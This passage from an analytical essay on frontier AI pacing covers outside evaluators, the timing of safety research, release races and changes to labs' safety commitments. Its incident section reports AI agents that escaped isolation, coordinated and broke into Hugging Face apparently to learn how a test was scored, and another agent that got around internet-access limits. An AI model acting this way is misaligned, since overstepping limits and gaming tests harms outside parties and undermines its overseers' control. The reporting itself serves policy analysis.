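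- Internal use: how much AI research the rival's unreleased models are doing. A company could start no new large run and still speed up by giving its best model more research to do.

Companies have commercial reasons to hide all three. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't publish. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had removed a lot from METR's report because details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. So publishing enough to reassure rivals might also help them develop AI faster.

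An outside evaluator could solve this by examining the details in private and telling rivals only whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an organisation such as METR could let rivals learn of internal progress sooner, which would sustain restraint in more situations.

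Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to what this would take. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

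OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November 2026, two months after Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. METR's work concentrates on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. That work would not cover how OpenAI divides its chips or how much research its models do.

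In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on its approved list.

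These limits matter more for checking a company's pace than for testing a model's behaviour. An evaluator can learn much about a model from the model itself. But a company that was secretly racing would leave the secret project out of the evaluator's assignment, and the evaluator would most likely hear of it from an employee or an internal message. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and a rival would at least learn that OpenAI had declined to answer a question.

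Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. METR's presence at both companies could help because, if they allowed it, METR could measure the pace of both in the same way. That would still leave out the other frontier companies, and Amodei wants governments to require them to admit evaluators too.

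The findings would also have to arrive quickly. METR's report on Anthropic's progress appeared in November 2026, after a process that Anthropic began earlier that year. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, longer than the three months in which Gan places most of the danger. During a crunch period, a rival waiting this long for reports might not learn of a breakaway until the race was over. Evaluators could shorten the wait by issuing a brief statement on each company's pace every week or two and providing the full evidence later.

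## Spending on safety early or late

Regardless of whether rivals can check on each other, every company has to choose between paying for its own safety research now and waiting for the crunch period. The timing matters because the same researchers and chips can reduce risk by very different amounts depending on when the company uses them.

### How safety knowledge builds up

In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the risk at every later moment by

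e^(−S)

A company that uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety adds about 0.086 units of knowledge a month. A year of this adds 1.03 units and cuts all later risk to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13 percent. Knowledge protects only the models that come after it, so knowledge gained in the first month of the takeoff protects far more models than knowledge gained in the last.

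Suppose a company does an extra year's worth of this research on top of its usual work. Without it, the 18-month takeoff has a cumulative risk of 1.39, three quarters of which falls in the last three months. Gan's formulas give these results for different dates:

| When the company does the extra research | Cumulative risk, first 15 months | Cumulative risk, last 3 months | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
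|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.35 | 1.04 | 75 |
| Before the takeoff begins | 0.12 | 0.37 | 39 |
| Just before the last 3 months | 0.35 | 0.37 | 51 |
| Evenly over the last 3 months | 0.35 | 0.53 | 58 |

Research before the takeoff does the most good because its benefits also apply during the first 15 months. A company that waits until the last three months to do the research learns gradually, so it faces much of the danger before the research is finished.

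The last row overstates the benefit of late research, because no company in the model could do that much in three months. Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the company's chips. If the company took all its chips away from customers and raised safety's share from 5 to 50 percent, it would learn only about twice as fast. Doing this for the last three months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, while doing it for the first three would lower it to about 65 percent with less than a fifth as many chips. Acting early does better partly because learning in the model depends on safety's share of the chips, not their number.

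Gan assumed the figure of 0.086 for how much researchers learn in a month. He chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, a government cap on the risk each company may run. If researchers learn much less than Gan assumed, spending early still reduces risk more than spending late, but neither reduces it much.

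Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates how one company should spread extra safety research over the takeoff if the research uses chips that would otherwise serve customers and the total loss of service is fixed. Giving the extra research a constant share of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58 percent. The best schedule Gan found for the same loss of service lowers it to 51 percent. This schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, just before the most dangerous three months. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the company has fewer chips to divert and its models are less useful.

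A limit on monthly risk would require some early safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap of, for example, 1 percent a month. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a company can promise to respect such a cap and still meet a deadline only if it builds up a minimum stock of safety knowledge in time. In the 18-month scenario, the last three months add about 0.35 a month to cumulative risk. Reducing that to 0.01 a month would take about 3.5 more units of knowledge, or more than three years of research at the usual rate. Even if the company used every chip for safety research before starting the takeoff, it would have to delay the takeoff by about 15 months.

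### Work that cannot be hurried

One consideration in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. More researchers can try more ideas at once, but they can't run an experiment that depends on next month's result until they have that result. For example, a company needs six months to find out whether a safeguard still works after six months of attacks.

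Ord also thought that recruiting and training should come early, so that they have more time to multiply later effort. A field of 100 researchers that doubles every three years will have 800 after nine years, but only 400 by then if it starts growing three years later. Changing direction is also easier early on. A company can redesign its security more cheaply before thousands of employees and customers depend on it.

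Ord recommended doing more of this preparatory work in the decade after 2014, with research on specific risks to follow. That decade is over, so a company can no longer cite his essay as a reason to delay that research. The remaining preparation is also more urgent if a crunch period is only a few years away.

AI could shorten some of these sequences. A model that reasons faster than people do can get from one result to the next idea in minutes. But it can't make a six-month trial finish sooner, or give a regulator or a company's staff experience of working with a new safeguard.

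A month's pause in capability research also sets the company back more if it comes later in the takeoff. Under Gan's assumptions about growth in computing power, a company that paused for the first month would finish the takeoff about 11 days late. If it paused for the eighteenth month instead, it would finish about 29 days late, because it would have far more chips sitting idle. In the earlier dollar example, where a month's head start was worth $5 billion to each of three companies, the company would give up about $1.8 billion in expected prize money by pausing early and about $4.7 billion by pausing late.

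Companies may also hold back near the end because the danger is greater, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but a company that relies on this is betting that its rivals will hold back too.

### The case for waiting

When thousands of people called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because developers could not have done much with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and thinks another year or two with models like these could greatly reduce the risk.

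This is a good reason to do much of the experimental work after 2023, but not to leave it until the crunch period. Amodei wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability. His argument also applies mainly to experiments on models. Companies could have used a pause in 2023 to train researchers, improve security or agree on how outsiders should inspect them. Amodei also had a commercial reason to dislike the proposal, since Anthropic was then a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

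Early research can also aim at the wrong systems. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because people see a risk less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spent years on a method for controlling one kind of AI might find that companies had built another. But early work also has greater reach. In the extra-year example, research before the takeoff would do as much good as research during the last three months even if only about 45 percent of its findings applied. Early work on general problems, such as how to detect deception, is more likely to meet that threshold than work tied to one design.

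A more recent argument for waiting is that AI can do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this on ten failures that public tests already measure, such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. AI agents proposed methods and data for further training to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's abilities. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. They also worked on a test withheld from the agents, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

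Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the researchers, given the time limit and the single attempt each submitted. But a company can run many such agents at once, so the result is still good evidence that AI can speed up safety research on failures that people know how to measure.

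A company in a crunch period would also have to worry about failures nobody can measure yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-led research could produce convincing but wrong safety results even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. Much alignment research deals with vague questions that have no clear score, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. People have trouble supervising this work, and AI agents may miss the same errors people do. Developers would then train the next model with false confidence, which is worse than knowing they have no solution. A crunch period would presumably make this more likely, because there would be less time to check the work.

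In the extra-year example, AI would have to make late research about three and a half times as productive to match the same effort before the takeoff. Gan gives a similar figure for the schedule that starts with safety, which remains best, relative to serving customers, unless safety research becomes at least 3.16 times as productive by the end of the takeoff. Even that increase may not be enough to change the result. AI agents could plausibly exceed these figures at running experiments and fixing measurable faults. It is much less clear that they would do so at judging whether a powerful model is safe, since people may be unable to tell good judgments from bad ones.

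Early and late spending also suit different work. The agents in the August study needed tests that people had already built, and a company that wants to use AI researchers in the crunch period will need many more such tests, as well as ways to catch mistakes in the agents' work and a secure place to run the agents. All of this has to be ready before the agents can help, so expecting a lot of help from AI later is partly a reason to spend more now.

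### What a company will choose

A sensible plan for society would therefore put much of the safety effort before the crunch period and concentrate on research that is slow, general or needed to supervise AI researchers later. A company has several reasons to do less of this early work than would be best for society.

One reason to delay safety spending is that a company can set aside less money today to cover a later bill. A company that expects a 15 percent annual return on its investments can set aside $66 million now to pay a $100 million bill in three years. At the 3 percent rate in Gan's model, it would have to set aside about $92 million, so waiting saves the company much more at 15 percent. Over a few months the difference is small, so discounting matters mainly while the crunch period still looks years away.

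The company may also not be at the frontier by then. If it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being there, it will expect its research to protect its own most dangerous models only a third of the time. Society benefits if somebody else uses the research, but the company may not, and publishing the results gives them to its rivals for free.

Actual spending on safety research seems to be low. Gan cites Anthropic figures in which safety accounted for about 6 percent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. He also cites a 2024 paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since computing power is only part of a budget and one week may not be typical. Still, the gap is wide, and Anthropic talks about safety more than most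 of its competitors.

Frequent releases take safety staff away from slower research. Suppose a safety team needs six weeks to test each new model. If the company releases one every eight weeks, the team has a quarter of its time left for longer projects, and if it releases one every six weeks, it has none. A manager who moves people from a three-year project to next month's launch can see what the company gains, but the loss may not appear until the crunch period, by which time the manager may have changed jobs.

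Companies can also cancel part of a safety improvement by developing AI faster. If each month of safety research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and companies kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent, which loses about a quarter of the improvement.

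Plans to spend on safety later have a different weakness: the company may not carry them out. Suppose a company announces that it will stop capability research for a month near the end of the takeoff and put everything into safety. The announcement may reassure regulators and attract researchers straight away, while the company gives up nothing until the month arrives. By then it already has those benefits, the pause would shorten its lead by almost a month, and it still takes into account only part of the danger to everyone else. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because whoever made it has good reason to abandon it when the time comes. The company may have sincerely intended to pause and still change its mind, especially if a rival is close behind.

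A company can also keep a pledge while the pledged amount becomes a much smaller share of its resources. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 20 percent of the original amount would be less than 0.1 percent of its total after four years. A pledge of 20 percent of all future chips would grow with the company's supply, but the company would also have more to gain by breaking it.

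If-then commitments are one way to make a promise of later safety spending more binding. Early spending doesn't depend on a promise, because a company can't take back what its researchers have learned and has little reason to remove security it has already paid for. A company that doubts it will keep such a promise should therefore spend more now than one that expects to keep it. Outsiders should also give a company more credit for finished work than for an equally large plan.

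### Releasing first or learning from a rival

The release date also affects how much a company learns about a model before customers use it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release a model now or wait one period and test it first. If a company releases now and the model turns out to be unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the model. Otherwise it keeps selling the model, and keeps more than half the market if its rival releases later. A rival that waits can learn from the first release, because the two models probably have similar faults.

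Suppose that a safe model earns $1 billion a period, that an unsafe one costs $1 billion in liability, and that the chance of being unsafe is 55 percent. The two models are either both safe or both unsafe. Testing for one period would reveal which, and a company that releases a safe model first keeps 80 percent of the market. The formulas in the paper then give these expected profits, in millions of dollars:

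| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 225, B 225 | A 90, B 260 |
| **A releases now** | A 260, B 90 | A 175, B 175 |

Choi and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which each of two companies earns more by releasing its model now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested models and earn less than if they had both waited. This race is more likely when the first mover has a larger advantage. If the tests are perfect, it is also more likely when the models are more similar, because the companies are then more likely to have safe models at the same time and compete for the same customers.

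If the faults in the two models were unrelated, each company would wait when it expected the other to wait, because releasing early alone would earn it $310 million instead of $349 million. If it expected its rival to release early, it would do the same, because it would earn $299 million instead of $288 million. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of early release to fear of missing out. Here, unlike in the table, the companies could avoid it just by being confident that neither would rush.

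Companies can also be too reluctant to release first when tests are poor and the first mover gains little. Suppose the chance of being unsafe is 60 percent, testing catches only three quarters of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If one company releases first, it earns $40 million, while its rival, which waits and follows only if nothing goes wrong, earns $160 million. If both wait, each earns about $69 million. So neither wants to go first, although one early release would raise their combined profit from $138 million to $200 million.

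This is too little entry only from the companies' point of view, because they bear just part of the harm an unsafe model does. If the total harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, the public is better off when both companies wait.

For frontier models, premature release looks like the bigger problem. The companies use similar methods and have faced similar faults. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems without being asked to, and writes that less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. That would be a sensible way to learn from a rival's mistake, but companies that replace one another at the top of the rankings every few weeks don't wait long to see what goes wrong elsewhere. Their short leads suggest that the advantage of going first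 may be modest, which weakens the case for a race to the bottom in the strict sense. When the tests are perfect, fear of missing out requires only about half the advantage that a race to the bottom does.

A company can wait to learn from a rival's mistake when the fault is correctable, such as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can always withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a company may be unable to switch off a model that has escaped its control. In either case, the company that waited would learn about the danger too late to avoid being exposed to it.

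Choi and colleagues also leave out company spending on model safety and the work an unreleased model can do inside the company. A company could test a model for months before releasing it and meanwhile use it to build the next one. Customers would be safer during those months, but the delayed release would not postpone the crunch period.

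## Voluntary commitments and delays under competition

Several companies have announced in advance what they will do if their models become dangerous, so that their promises of later safety spending are harder to abandon. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

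### How an if-then commitment should work

An if-then commitment ties a capability that tests can detect, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, to a set of safeguards. If a model has the capability, the company must wait until the safeguards are ready before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, ASL-3 was stricter, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

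The promise is easy to agree to because the stricter safeguards are not due until the danger appears. People who expect dangerous AI next year can support the same policy as people who expect it in thirty years, since they disagree only about when it will take effect. The promise also gives staff a reason to start early, because an unfinished safeguard would delay a launch. Anthropic (2026) says its policy had this effect. To meet ASL-3, it developed more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it had the full set of safeguards in use in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

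Early safety policies will have flaws because they cover models that don't exist yet. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Karnofsky, who later led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's policy, argued that research alone might take decades to produce mature methods, so companies should publish rough commitments and keep revising them. Revisions can improve a policy, but a commitment doesn't restrain a company that can rewrite it when a rival gets close. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, without any outsider's agreement. The main penalty for weakening the policy is damage to the company's reputation, including among its own staff.

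### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this clause was in a footnote, and that many people thought the promise to pause was binding.

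Anthropic relaxed other promises as they came due. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but had not published the detailed warning tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Also in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for each change, but it made both around the time when the original wording would have constrained it.

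Some revisions probably improved Anthropic's policy. The company used to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, but switched to every six months because the shorter interval left too little time to develop better tests. Anthropic (2026) reported several breaches of its rules in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing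 ahead." Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of implementing the highest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic retained some promises about delay but made them depend on its competitors. These promises apply to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which are the models that would bring on a crunch period.

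| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
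| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three, and it describes the race that Amodei says American companies are in. Anthropic made clear in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this race is the situation in which pausing would hurt it most.

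The promise to match careful competitors is more useful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies need this kind of reciprocity to hold back together. But some company has to be careful first. If every company promised to take precautions only after all the others had, they could all keep their promises without any taking precautions. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint, calling an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

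### Deciding when the danger has arrived

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials with human participants were more informative but took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was itself unsure how high the risk was, it had little evidence to offer other companies and governments.

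A company also has a reason not to find its model dangerous, because that finding triggers expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund give this as one of the justifications for version 3.0. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

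Even this threshold may be hard to apply. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. This comes close to the threshold, but METR compared two recent years, and only on well-specified tasks, so its estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### What critics thought they had been promised

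One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected if-then commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier essays had discussed escape clauses. Both accounts can be true, because some of his colleagues may have described the policy to outsiders as unconditional even though his essays did include exceptions.

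Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for a company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not honour. They also liked the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they would have preferred more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

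They also describe a change in the starting point of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals are careful or far behind. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the stronger safeguards would stay in place only under the old policy.

### Promises tied to the least careful company

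OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was a focus of criticism.

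The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies use it. In the earlier example, four careful companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10 percent chance, for a total risk of 13.5 percent. If one careful company relaxes and its own risk doubles to 2 percent, the total rises by less than a percentage point, to 14.4 percent, and the company could call that increase too small to matter. If all four reason this way and relax, the total reaches 17 percent.

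Competition was already affecting tests by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that month that some testers got only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI was also automating more of its testing, and automated tests take less time, so a shorter review is not always worse, though testers can't run month-long experiments in a few days.

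At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, jointly agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement has no exception for companies whose rivals are careless, but it also has no penalties, and each company sets its own thresholds.

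Most of the leading developers did publish a safety framework. xAI produced a draft, promised a finished version within three months and missed that date, as TechCrunch reported in May 2025. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 percent. These scores measure the quality of the documents, not whether the companies follow them. Wang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company that does good security work in secret would also score zero, so these results probably understate what the companies have done. Still, companies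 readily publish documents but give outsiders much less evidence about measures that are expensive or hard to observe.

The most recent group promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan lists four layers of control that each company is to set up:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and how they behave
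- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board, independent of management, that reviews the findings

The six companies also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not limit the speed of development or require the companies to publish audit results. The signatories write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Much of the accord adds little to existing practice. Mowshowitz observes in thezvi that the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, and he doubts that the tests constrain the companies.

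### The July incident and the delays that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

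In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access. According to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

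Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped using new frontier models for capability research in the first 14 days after training them, though it may use them for safety research straight away. These later delays did not follow directly from an incident. La Nación reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to alignment and security.

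Other companies did less, or at least announced less. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, and a month later its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing. Google restricted early access to its first Gemini 4 model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that count is right, Google was releasing models rapidly in the weeks when Anthropic was delaying a training run.

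### Which delays were costly choices

A delay is the strongest evidence of a company's willingness to hold back when the company could have profited by continuing. OpenAI's pauses mostly don't meet this condition. A company whose agents have attacked a stranger's computers has to find out why, or it risks lawsuits, investigations and another attack. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's product as well as the public. These decisions show that a company can halt expensive work at short notice, but not that it would do so before anything had gone wrong.

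The strongest examples of voluntary delay are older. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished a powerful chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for further testing, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei says probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." That is his own estimate, but a rival's customers could see that the model was not on general sale.

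The training delay is harder to judge. Amodei says it was not a response to an incident, and in The Business Times' *Beyond our control* he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the company did change its schedule. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so some of the delay may have been justified on commercial grounds alone.

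WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, because the shares had fallen the week before and funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

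The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic only slightly for now. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last one did, and researchers keep using the old model during the two weeks, the company loses only two or three days of progress. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose a week. The rule would therefore slow a company more in a crunch period, when it would be most tempted to drop the rule. The rule also relies on Anthropic to distinguish safety research from capability research, and improving a model's ability to follow instructions can be both.

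Pressure from staff may partly explain some of these choices. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company that ignored them might lose researchers it needs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside.

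### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing companies limits its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest. If no company limits its research, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into it, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Research limit (% of computing power) | Response of the two rivals (%) | Probability of catastrophe if one company obeys the limit (%) | Probability if all three obey it (%) |
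|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 |

In each case, one company's restraint reduces risk by 27 to 30 percent as much as the same limit would if it applied to every company. Part of the reduction comes from the restrained company's own models, which become safer, and part from its rivals, which slow down a little. In the earlier dollar example, a month's head start is worth $5 billion to each of three evenly matched companies, or 2.5 percent of its $200 billion stake. If one company almost stops, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of winning the $300 billion prize. A month's head start is then worth about $5.6 billion to each, but its stake has grown to about $250 billion, so it gains slightly less by hurrying, relative to its stake, and has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that with a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one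 company would make its rivals speed up.

The restrained company bears most of the cost. If it keeps to the 0.06 percent limit, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Under Gan's formulas, its expected value, after allowing for delay and the risk of catastrophe, falls from $48 billion to about $38 billion, so a board that cared only about money would not agree to the limit. Each rival's value rises from $48 billion to about $100 billion, because the rivals face less danger and have lost a competitor.

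A six-week delay is much smaller. If one of three evenly matched companies arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent, a loss of about $7 billion. If its rivals don't react, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three delayed by six weeks, the probability would fall to about 72 percent, and each would lose only interest, less than $1 billion, because none would fall behind.

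In Gan's model, each company chooses its pace only once and cares only about its stake, so one company's example can't persuade another. Anthropic hopes to show other companies and lawmakers that a delay is possible, but Gan's results would not show such an effect. The weeks after ChatGPT's launch are a discouraging precedent, though that delay was private, so competitors had no example to follow.

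### How the nuclear industry policed itself

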